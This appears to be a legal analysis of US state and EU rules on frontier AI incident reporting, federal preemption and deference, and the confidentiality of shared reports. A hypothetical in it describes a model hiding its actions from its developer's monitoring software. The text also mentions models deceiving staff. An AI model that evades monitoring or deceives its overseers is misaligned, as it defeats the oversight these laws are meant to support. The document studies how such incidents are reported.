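Existing federal arrangements fall far short of these tests. In August 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, announced the first two testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release, for research and testing.

A testing agreement with CAISI may not count as guidance, and it serves a different purpose from an incident report. A developer could let CAISI test every model it built and never tell the government about an accident inside the company. Even if a state counted the agreement as guidance, it would have no reporting standard to compare with its own unless the agreement contained one.

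CAISI could, however, publish guidance on incident reporting. A short document that listed the four state triggers and recommended reporting them to CAISI within 72 hours could qualify in California and New York without an act of Congress. This may be the quickest way to a first designation. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft would have written CAISI into statute, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. That would make CAISI more permanent, but a state would still need a reporting standard to designate.

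Days before the June draft appeared, President Donald Trump also signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An executive order might count as federal law or guidance, depending on its terms and legal basis. Even so, this order can't substitute for incident reporting, because reviewing a new model is different from reporting that something has gone wrong. Guidance issued under the order could itself be a candidate if it covered incidents. Trump's earlier order against state AI laws set no safety standard that a developer could follow instead.

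The White House has since moved towards audits. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that it had unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December the Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This deadline is the closest federal counterpart to the Illinois audit condition, but whether it "requires" audits in the Illinois sense depends on the legal authority behind it. A company can also hire an auditor without telling anyone about an incident, so the deadline meets at most one part of what Illinois needs.

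### CIRCIA, a different way to avoid duplicate reports

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) resembles the state reporting rules more closely. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a rule for companies in critical sectors such as energy, health care and information technology. These companies will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

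CISA proposed its CIRCIA rule in April 2024. The act called for a final version by October 2025, but the agency postponed its target to May 2026. Companies don't have to report under the act until a final rule takes effect, so a developer needs to check whether one has before treating the act's reporting requirements as binding.

CIRCIA has the same deadline as the New York and Illinois laws, but it would fail the equivalence test on other grounds. It requires the victim of a cyber incident to report it. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, CIRCIA would require a report from the hospital, whereas the state laws would require one from the developer of the agent's model. A developer would have to report under CIRCIA if thieves entered its systems and stole a model's weights, but probably not if the model deceived its staff without compromising any computer system. Congress also wrote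 CIRCIA for a different purpose, to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks, which overlap with only one kind of catastrophic risk in the state laws.

CIRCIA is more useful as an example of how to avoid duplicate reports. A company does not have to report to CISA if a law, regulation or contract already requires it to give substantially similar information to another federal agency within a substantially similar time. The exemption applies only when CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a working mechanism for sharing the reports.

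California's clause excuses the second report even if the state never sees the first. New York requires the developer to send it a copy of the first. CIRCIA makes the two agencies responsible for sharing the report, so the developer files only once. But the developer has to file twice until the agencies reach an agreement, which may take years.

Cal OES could probably adopt the same approach without a new statute by delaying designation until the relevant federal agency had agreed in writing to forward reports. The agreement would also have to address public-records law, since two governments would hold copies. Illinois has less freedom to wait because it has a duty to designate.

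### The bills before Congress

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft bill would have made the deference clauses largely irrelevant. Roll Call reports that it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. A document from Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those that the bill would have "federalized", though the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal standards.

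On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, as announced in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It took up the June draft's provisions on frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, says the bill's framework would take precedence over new state laws on incident reporting, third-party audits and risk disclosure. The word "new" suggests that the bill targets future legislation more than the three laws already passed.

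Trahan's November revision went further in the states' favour. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed. The revision also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

Two more proposals followed by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Both proposals, like the revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.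 Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main features | Effect on state frontier laws | Could a state designate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Public safety frameworks, audits, whistleblower protection | Preempted for three years | Largely pointless, since the state duties would be suspended |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Incident reporting, audits, risk disclosure | Precedence over new state laws in these areas | Possibly, where state duties survived |
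| FRONTIER Act (November revision) | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws stand | Yes, if its reporting rules are strict enough |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Stronger state laws stand | Only if it includes an adequate duty to report incidents |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability | Stronger state laws stand | Only if it includes an adequate duty to report incidents |

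The FRONTIER Act is the clearest candidate because its design included incident reporting from the start. Licensing and embedded evaluators may give the government far more information than an incident form does, but they don't replace the form under the state tests. Even if an evaluator working inside a company learned of an accident the same day, a state agency would still need to find a federal standard that required the *developer* to report it by a set deadline.

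A deference clause is useful only if federal law leaves the state's law in force. Under the June draft, a developer would have had no state report to replace. With a federal floor, it would have to file both a state and a federal report, and designation would be the main way to avoid filing twice. The change in the bills since June therefore makes the state clauses more likely to matter.

None of the proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as of 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Even if a bill becomes law, it might not produce a standard at once. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would take 18 months to start.

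### Whether deference protects state laws from implied preemption

Morrison Foerster argues that the deference clauses may be a "safety valve" that makes courts less likely to find implied preemption.

Courts infer preemption in two main situations. The first is when a state law conflicts with federal law, either because nobody can obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals. The second is when Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that states cannot add rules of their own, even ones identical to the federal rules.

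Suppose Congress passes an incident-reporting law that doesn't mention the states, and a developer challenges SB 53. The developer could rarely claim that obeying both laws is impossible, because it can file two reports. It would have to argue that the duplicate forms and deadlines obstruct a federal aim, such as a uniform national system. That argument is much weaker if California has designated the federal law, because the developer can then satisfy both governments with one report.

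This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't cover express preemption. If Congress bars states from requiring frontier developers to report incidents, the state duty disappears, even if the state's law defers to federal requirements. Deference also doesn't help much if a court decides that Congress has taken over the whole field, because even a state rule that matches the federal one would then be invalid.

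The argument also depends on the state designating the federal law. Morrison Foerster itself points out that state officials have broad discretion over this. More seriously, they must refuse a federal rule that is clearly weaker than the state's. If Congress deliberately chose a ten-day deadline to give companies time to investigate before reporting, New York could not lawfully designate that rule, and its 72-hour deadline would still conflict with Congress's choice. The clause therefore removes the conflict when the two rules are already similar, which is when a court was least likely to find one.

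The clauses may themselves create a preemption problem, because they make it a violation of state law to fail to meet a federal standard. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a state crime to break federal registration rules for foreigners. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), it rejected state-law claims that a company had deceived a federal regulator, because such claims interfered with the regulator's power to deal with fraud. A developer facing a California fine for a late federal report could argue that only the federal agency should punish it.

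California would have good answers. Immigration has long been a federal matter, while protecting public safety is traditionally a state responsibility. The developer would also have chosen the federal route freely and could have avoided the problem by reporting to Cal OES in the usual way. Because of these differences, the clause would probably survive unless Congress has made clear that it wants only federal enforcement.

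Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses may also influence whether Congress expressly preempts state law. The evidence for this is thin. The June 2026 draft still contained preemption, although California and New York had already enacted their clauses. The later bills leave stronger state laws in place, but Hashim and colleagues treat this as a shift in what is politically acceptable and do not credit the clauses.

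### One national standard

One argument for a single national standard is that it would reduce duplication, as deference is supposed to do. Developers would have to learn only one definition of an incident and one deadline. One agency would also see every report, so it could notice when similar failures occurred at different companies. OpenAI's argument about federal expertise also supports a single standard. Trahan's office argued that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". Obernolte added that a clear federal framework would promote innovation and help the United States keep its lead in AI.

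Some supporters of the state laws partly agree. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, acknowledged that federal action would be preferable, according to the law firm Akerman. When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. There may also be enough agreement to start a federal framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks.

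The simplest option would be for Congress to adopt SB 53 as the national rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls the law a good first step but "woefully inadequate" for that purpose. It argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their safety commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also objects that the law sets no minimum for those commitments, so a company could in effect publish a framework saying that it does almost nothing because it considers the risks unimportant.

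The group's other two objections concern what happens after the law passes. California's legislature is active enough to amend SB 53 when the technology changes, but Congress can take years to amend a statute even when most people agree on the change. The group therefore wants to give a federal agency the power to update which models, developers and incidents the law covers. It also wants to give federal experts the authority to act in an emergency. Under SB 53, a company that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty to reduce it.

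The criticism about updating is the most relevant to incident reports. A fixed national list of incidents could quickly become outdated, and states could not fill the gap if Congress had also preempted them. The criticism about verification also applies, since a regulator that relies on companies to report their own failures needs a way to find any they leave out. Illinois partly addresses this with audits, but SB 53 does not.

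These weaknesses would matter less if the federal law set only a minimum, because states could add what was missing. Much of the opposition to the June draft was therefore about its preemption clause. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful on balance as written because it displaced so much state law. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That is close to the test in the state clauses, except that Congress, rather than a state agency, would decide whether the federal rule met it.

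## How US state agencies may pass reports on, and whether secrecy travels with them

A state agency that holds an incident report may want to share it, for example with a federal agency that can judge how serious the incident was. All three state laws allow some sharing, but none requires it. Each state's exemption from public-records requests covers only its own agencies, so a copy sent to another government is subject to that government's disclosure law.

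### What each state may send

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Cal OES or Attorney General | New York office | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, or Attorney General |
| Recipients of incident reports | Legislature, Governor, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, "appropriate State agencies" |
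| Internal-use summaries | No express power to send | Same recipients as incident reports | No express power to send |
| Employees' reports | Same recipients as incident reports | Not mentioned | No express power to send |
| Risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security | Sender must "strongly consider" them | Sender may consider them | Sender must "strongly consider" them |

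An official can meet the duty to "strongly consider" the risks by thinking hard about a developer's trade secrets and then sending the report anyway. None of the three laws requires the agency to tell the developer that it is sending a copy, so the developer would struggle to object in time. The laws also don't require the agency to get a promise of secrecy from the recipient.

New York's list of factors leans towards sharing. The office must consider how severe the incident was, whether the risk continues, and whether it needs to coordinate with other agencies, while considering the risks of disclosure is optional. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the power to share as discretionary. The only recipient the office must consider is the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, who announced a dedicated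 AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That unit will probably receive forwarded reports most often.

California's list is narrower, but the state has not said publicly how it will use it. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's November report on SB 53, counts the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

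Employees' reports need more protection than SB 53 gives them. An engineer who warns the California Attorney General about a catastrophic risk may be easy to identify from the details, and the Attorney General may forward the warning to the Governor, the Legislature or a federal agency. The four risks that officials must weigh do not include retaliation against the employee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not require employees' reports to the authorities to be kept anonymous or confidential. These reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the exemption would not stop a recipient from naming the engineer to the company.

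### Other states and foreign regulators

SB 53 does not name other states or foreign governments as recipients. A California official who wanted to warn New York would have to argue that the New York office is an "appropriate state agency". That argument is weak because the phrase follows "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government", and the first two are plainly California's own. California's Public Records Act also supports the narrower reading. Its definition of "state agency", as shown in the California Department of Managed Health Care's *California Public Records Act* (2004), leaves out bodies established under certain articles of the California constitution, which makes sense only if the term means California bodies. That definition does not apply to SB 53, so it is evidence only of ordinary usage.

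The Illinois act is less ambiguous because the text published by the Illinois General Assembly capitalizes "State", which is how the act refers to Illinois throughout.

Cal OES may send an incident report to the federal government, and SB 53 does not limit what a federal agency does with it next. A warning from California could therefore reach New York indirectly, through a federal agency, although it would arrive later and California would have lost control of it. The developer could also send New York a copy directly.

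New York's phrase, "other governmental entities," is much wider than California's closed list, and the RAISE Act does not define it. The phrase certainly includes federal agencies and, on any natural reading, agencies of other states. It is less clear whether the phrase includes the EU's AI Office. A foreign regulator is a governmental entity in ordinary English, and the legislature knew of California's list and chose not to copy it. New York's Freedom of Information Law, the state's public-records statute, also uses "other governmental entity" in its definition of an agency, but it requires the entity to perform a function for the state or its municipalities, a limit the RAISE Act does not have.

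The best argument against the wide reading is that the same paragraph of the act exempts transmitted reports from New York's own records law, an exemption that would not protect a report in Brussels. This suggests the drafters were thinking mainly of recipients inside the state. But a provision can cover more than its drafters' main example, and a court would probably uphold a transfer abroad if the office could show a real need to coordinate. The office could settle the question in advance with a regulation.

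### Internal-use summaries

Internal-use summaries may be the most useful documents for another government, since they concern models that no outsider can examine. California and Illinois authorise officials to pass on "reports of critical safety incidents" but do not mention the summaries. Because the California legislature listed two other kinds of document, a court would probably infer that it left out the summaries deliberately. Both states require officials to limit access to personnel with "a specific need to know".

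A lawyer for Cal OES could reply that the need-to-know rule does not specify whose personnel it covers. On that view, a federal biologist helping the state assess a weapons risk would qualify. This reading is less far-fetched in California than elsewhere, because Cal OES runs its filing portal through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which by state law includes representatives from the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. A federal officer stationed there might read a summary without anyone "transmitting" it. But Cal OES would still lack an express power to send a copy to Washington.

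New York does not have this difficulty, because it may send summaries to the same recipients as incident reports. A large developer that files the same summary in all three states should therefore expect that if any of them passes it on, it will be New York.

### One report in Albany, Washington and Sacramento

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer finds that a model its own staff use has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer reports this to the New York office on 4 March and explains how the model avoided detection. The next day the office sends one copy to CAISI and another to Cal OES. A journalist hears a rumour and asks all three bodies for the report.

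New York's Freedom of Information Law governs the copy held by the office. The RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, exempts that copy as "a report of a critical safety incident submitted to the office", so the office can refuse a request for it. If the office had also sent a copy to the state's Attorney General, the exemption for transmitted reports would cover the second copy.

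An exemption of this kind lets an agency refuse a request for a report, but does not by itself forbid the agency to publish it. It also does not settle whether a court can order the agency to give the report to someone suing the developer, which depends on the rules of evidence.

If a state agency passes a report to CAISI, the federal Freedom of Information Act covers CAISI's copy, because the act applies to records a federal agency has obtained as well as those it has written. New York's exemption does not apply to that copy. The act allows agencies to withhold records under secrecy rules in other statutes only if those statutes are federal, so CAISI needs a ground in federal law to refuse a request for the report.

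The most likely exemption is Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and commercial or financial information that comes from a person and is privileged or confidential. Gorsuch (2019), writing for the Supreme Court in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, explained what "confidential" means. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received through the food stamp programme. The lower courts sided with the newspaper because publication was unlikely to cause the shops substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped the requirement to show such harm. The Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* quotes the holding that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government "under an assurance of privacy".

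The developer's report fits much of this. Companies keep such failures private, and the information came from a person in the legal sense, even though a state office passed it on. Two points are less certain.

The first is the assurance, which New York gave, in effect, by statute, but CAISI may have said nothing when it received the copy. The words "at least" in the holding leave open whether an assurance is necessary, and a court might accept New York's. CAISI could avoid the argument by promising confidentiality in writing before it takes the report.

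The other uncertainty is whether an account of an accident is *commercial*. A description of the developer's monitoring software probably is, because a competitor could use it. The bare statement that a model deceived its developer on a certain date may not be, even if its release would hurt the company's share price. The federal act requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt part, so CAISI might have to black out some paragraphs and release the rest, whereas New York exempts the whole report. A separate exemption for national security would protect any properly classified information, but most incident reports will not contain any.

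The developer might not hear about the request. Under a 1987 executive order, federal agencies generally notify the "submitter" before they release business information that may be confidential, and the order expressly counts state governments as submitters. CAISI could therefore comply by writing to the New York office. Unless that office told the developer, the developer would have no chance to object or go to court to block the release.

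California's Public Records Act governs the third copy, held in Sacramento, and SB 53's exemption may not cover it. The text in Counsel Stack exempts an incident report "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services pursuant to this section", but the developer submitted this report to New York under New York law, and a New York official forwarded it. SB 53's reporting channel is for developers and members of the public, and an official acting for another state is not clearly either.

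Cal OES would argue, fairly, that the legislature wanted this kind of information kept secret however it arrived. But California's constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly, which favours the journalist. Cal OES would then have to rely on general protections, such as the trade secret privilege or the rule that lets an agency withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. It might well win on the passage about evading the monitoring software, but it would have to justify the refusal on the facts, which SB 53 was meant to make unnecessary.

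The gap may be short-lived, because the developer must file its own report with California by 16 March, and that report is clearly exempt from disclosure. Until then, the New York copy could be California's only account of the incident. Even afterwards, the two reports may differ, and the journalist could request the unprotected New York copy. If Cal OES had to release it, the refusals in Albany and Washington would do little to keep its contents secret.

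Illinois's exemption is better worded for this purpose because it covers any incident report "submitted to the Agency or the Attorney General" and doesn't require the sender to have acted under Illinois law. A copy forwarded from New York to either office would probably be exempt.

SB 53 also leaves a gap within California's own government. It exempts reports from the Public Records Act, but that act does not apply to the Legislature, the first recipient on the list. The Legislature's papers are governed by the Legislative Open Records Act, whose own exemptions may well protect a forwarded report, though SB 53 does not specify that they do.

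### Wrong section numbers

New York's exemption for internal-use summaries appears to contain a drafting error. It covers reports of internal-use risk assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to file the summaries is in section 1422. The error probably stems from California's law, where the filing duty is in the transparency section and the exemption correctly refers to that section. New York moved the duty to its reporting section but kept a reference to its transparency section.

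A journalist could argue that the exemption covers nothing because no summary is ever filed under section 1421. The office has a good argument that "pursuant to" can refer to the *assessments* and not to the filing, since section 1421 requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they assess risks from internal use. Courts prefer readings that give an exemption some effect, and this one also matches the duty in section 1422 to protect the summaries from unauthorised access. The office could also rely on the general exemption in New York's records law for trade secrets and for business information whose release would seriously harm a company's competitive position.

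The error is a bigger problem when the office shares a summary. New York lets the office transmit "reports" or "summaries", but the sentence that protects transmitted documents mentions only a "report". A strict reader could conclude that neither provision clearly protects a summary sent to the Attorney General. A court would probably not read the act so strictly, because it elsewhere calls the summaries "reports related to internal use". The legislature could remove the doubt by changing a few words.

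Illinois made a similar mistake. Its exemption covers employee reports "made under Section 30", but Section 30 is a general provision about other legal duties, and the employee protections are in Section 20. The matching entry in the state's Freedom of Information Act only refers back to the faulty list. A court could easily see what the legislature meant, since Section 30 doesn't provide for any employee reports.

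### Whether sharing a report waives its protection

An agency that sends a document to one outsider can sometimes lose the right to withhold it from everyone else. Under section 7921.505 of California's Government Code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, an agency that discloses an exempt record to "a member of the public" waives the listed exemptions and those in similar laws. A California appeal court said in *Pasadena Police Officers Association v. Superior Court* (2015), in a passage reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, that showing a document to someone who is not a member of the public is not a waiver.

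The Public Records Act does not count anyone acting for "a federal, state, or local agency" as a member of the public, so Cal OES can send a report to CAISI without waiving any exemption from disclosure. That wording does not cover foreign officials, and if "state agency" means a California agency, it may not cover New York officials either. On a strict reading, Cal OES would be disclosing a report to the public if it sent the report to a European regulator.

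The same section makes an exception to waiver when the recipient is a governmental agency that agrees to treat the material as confidential. The exception also requires that only people authorised in writing by the head of the receiving agency obtain the information, and that the agency use it only for purposes consistent with existing law. An informal promise over the telephone would not be a safe basis for relying on it. The exception only prevents waiver and does not give Cal OES a power to share that SB 53 withholds.

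Legal privilege works differently because it belongs to the developer, not the agency. Suppose the developer's lawyers investigate the incident and write a candid memorandum on who was at fault. The memorandum is privileged, so people who sue the company cannot normally obtain it. The state forms do not call for it, but the developer attaches it to its New York report to show that it is cooperating.

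In most American courts the developer would then lose the privilege against everyone. Companies have often argued for "selective waiver", which would let them show a privileged document to a regulator and still withhold it from private opponents. One federal appeals court accepted this in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), but most others have since rejected it, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012). California's state courts reached a similar result in *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), where a company had given its lawyers' report to federal authorities under confidentiality agreements.

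The argument for selective waiver is that companies would tell regulators more. The courts' main answer is that privilege exists so that clients speak frankly to their lawyers, and a company that chooses to show those communications to an outsider has given up their secrecy for its own advantage. This answer is weaker when the law compels disclosure, which courts generally do not treat as a waiver. But the three states compel only a short statement of facts. The facts themselves were never privileged, so a developer that files only what the form requires loses no privilege.

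In this example, the developer waives the privilege when it voluntarily discloses the memorandum to Albany. Forwarding the memorandum to Washington adds readers but does not waive the privilege again. If the developer had never voluntarily disclosed it, an agency that somehow held a copy could not waive the developer's privilege by passing it on.

### What a written agreement could fix

A confidentiality agreement between the New York office and a recipient could easily solve several of these problems. It could provide the assurance of privacy that strengthens a federal agency's case for withholding the report under Exemption 4, and a similar agreement would meet California's condition for avoiding waiver. It could also forbid the recipient to pass the report on without New York's consent, and require it to tell New York and the developer about any request for the report. A more cautious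 version would let federal staff read the report on New York's system without taking a copy. The federal agency would then probably have no report to release, although any notes its staff took would be federal records.

But an agreement between agencies cannot override disclosure laws. If California's Public Records Act requires Cal OES to release a document, it must do so even if it has promised New York to keep the document confidential. In *San Gabriel Tribune v. Superior Court* (1983), a California appeal court held that a city's assurance of confidentiality to a waste company could not turn a public record into a private one. An agreement also cannot add New York to the list of recipients in SB 53, or let California and Illinois share internal-use summaries when their statutes do not allow it. In most courts, it would not preserve the privilege in the lawyers' memorandum. Nor would it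 bind a court or a congressional committee that demanded the document.

The New York office would need little new authority to sign an agreement to keep a document secret. The US Constitution requires Congress's consent to some agreements between states and to agreements with foreign powers, but the Supreme Court has limited the rule for agreements between states to those that increase state power at the federal government's expense. A promise of secrecy hardly increases a state's power in that way.

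No agreement of this kind is publicly known among the three states or between any of them and a federal agency. New York and Illinois will not receive reports until January 2027, which may explain why neither has announced one, but California has been collecting reports for almost a year.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that an existing platform built for financial regulators could serve as a secure channel between states. The idea suits New York, whose office is part of a financial regulator. Unlike email, the platform would address the security of the transfer.

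The legal protection a channel gives to shared reports depends on the platform and on who uses it. For example, states license mortgage lenders and other financial firms through the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System. Congress has provided that information in that system keeps its confidentiality and privilege when shared among regulators who oversee mortgages or financial services. Cal OES and the Illinois agency deal with emergencies, so although they could perhaps receive a report through such a system, they could not count on that federal protection.

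Narayan's title is right that New York needs no new law to *send* a report. It is harder to guarantee that the report stays secret after it arrives, and only Congress can do that for every recipient in the country at once. CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents, contains the necessary wording. It exempts the incident reports it requires from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state and local records laws, and it provides that filing one does not waive any privilege or trade secret protection. No federal statute gives these protections to reports filed under the three state AI laws.

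## How the EU AI Office and national authorities share confidential information

New York's confidentiality rule does not bind the federal government when the state sends it an incident report. The EU has less of a problem here because Article 78 of the AI Act binds the European Commission and the authorities of all 27 member states, so a document the Commission sends to an Irish authority stays under the same duty of confidence. The harder questions are which authorities receive the document and how much of it a company under investigation or a journalist can obtain.

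### Who supervises models and who supervises systems

EU law distinguishes a general-purpose model from the AI systems that companies build on it, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, supervises the models. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law, supervise most of the systems.

The AI Office also has sole charge of some systems. The European Commission's *Article 75*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists systems built on a model from the same developer or another company in its group, and systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee certain sensitive systems, even where one company made both the system and the model. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI in critical infrastructure,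 and AI that helps courts.

Suppose an American developer sells an applicant-ranking tool built on a model it developed, and a Dutch company builds a competing tool on the same model. The AI Office supervises the model and the American tool, while the Dutch authority supervises the Dutch tool. If a fault in the model makes both tools discriminate against older applicants, each authority will hold part of the evidence.

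### Where serious-incident reports go

A developer that reports a model incident to the AI Office under Article 55 of the EU AI Act must also report it to national authorities "as appropriate", a phrase quoted in the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Act does not explain when reporting to national authorities is appropriate. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply, is no clearer, since its commitment on incidents uses the phrase "as applicable".

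The most sensible reading is that a developer should report to a national authority, as well as to the AI Office, only if that authority may have to act on the incident. If intruders tamper with a model on the developer's own servers and people are harmed, only the Commission has power over the model, so a report to the AI Office should be enough. If the model gives dangerous advice through a Dutch company's medical product, the Dutch authority may have to take that product off the market, so the developer should report there as well. If in doubt, a developer loses little by reporting to both, since Article 78 protects both copies. According to act legal, the Commission's reporting template also makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

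Providers of high-risk systems normally report incidents to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, and that authority must immediately notify the Commission (Article 73, ai-act-law.eu). Under the 2026 amendments, providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises now report to the AI Office instead. The Office must promptly send the relevant information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is located.

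This can leave out the country where the victims are. If the American tool discriminates against applicants in Spain and the developer's legal representative is in Ireland, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but the new paragraph does not expressly require it to inform the Spanish one. The paragraph also does not cover reports about models. If a developer reports a model incident only to the AI Office, national authorities may not learn of it unless the Office chooses to tell them.

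Few reports will follow the high-risk route soon, because the amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### How a national authority asks about a model

The Dutch authority investigating the Dutch tool may need the model's test results, which only the American developer has. It must first make all appropriate efforts to get them itself. If it fails and cannot finish its investigation without them, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3). The Office has at most 30 days to supply any information it considers relevant to whether the tool complies with the act. Since the Office judges relevance, it could send a few pages of test results without sharing the rest of the developer's documentation.

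If the AI Office does not have the information, it can demand it from the developer. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the demand to state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted and a deadline. The Office first used its powers to request information from model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Thirty days may be tight if the Office has to request the information first, because the developer needs time to answer.

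The 2026 amendments kept this procedure and added another. A national authority that suspects an infringement involving a system under the AI Office's supervision can now ask the Office to investigate. The Office has four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't. If it acts, it must report major developments to the country that asked, but "without disclosing any confidential information", so that country may not see the evidence.

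These requests go through a single contact point in each member state. Only eight states had notified the Commission of theirs by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

### What else the 2026 amendments changed

The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, changes who receives information about the systems that the AI Office supervises, but leaves Article 78 unchanged. When the Office formally demands information from a company, it must send a copy of the demand, but not of the answer, to the authority of the company's member state. If it appoints outside experts or auditors to help monitor these systems, it must share their findings with the relevant national authorities.

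Under a new limit, authorities may use the information the AI Office collects with these powers "only for the purpose of this Regulation". An explanatory recital applies the same idea to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Officials enforcing one of the two laws should use information gathered under the other only if the company agrees. The limit covers information about systems, but not what the Office learns about models under Article 91.

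The amendments also require bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, to request AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority. These bodies can obtain the documents they need for their work, and the authority will get them from the company if necessary. They keep any powers under other laws to ask the company directly. Copies are easier to track because one authority handles them, but these bodies now depend on that authority to respond promptly.

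| Document | First recipient | Next recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report on a general-purpose model | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | No express duty to forward it |
| Incident report on a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises | AI Office | Authority of the provider's member state |
| Incident report on any other high-risk system | National authority | Commission, immediately |
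| Documentation of a model | AI Office, on request | National authority that needs it to finish investigating a high-risk system, within 30 days |
| Findings of outside experts who monitor systems for the AI Office | AI Office | Relevant national authorities |

### What Article 78 protects

Article 78(1), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (organisations that assess high-risk products before sale) to confidentiality. It also binds "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation", which is broad enough to cover a consultant who reads an incident report for the AI Office. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. They would hesitate to share information with a recipient that might leak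 it.

All of them must handle information in a way that protects five interests in particular:

- intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code
- effective enforcement of the act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

The protection for trade secrets does not apply in cases exempted by the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as when a person reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

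Under Article 78, an official in Brussels has to consider what each part of a report would reveal, whereas New York's exemption makes every report secret in its entirety. The date of an accident may be harmless even if the next paragraph explains how to bypass the model's safeguards.

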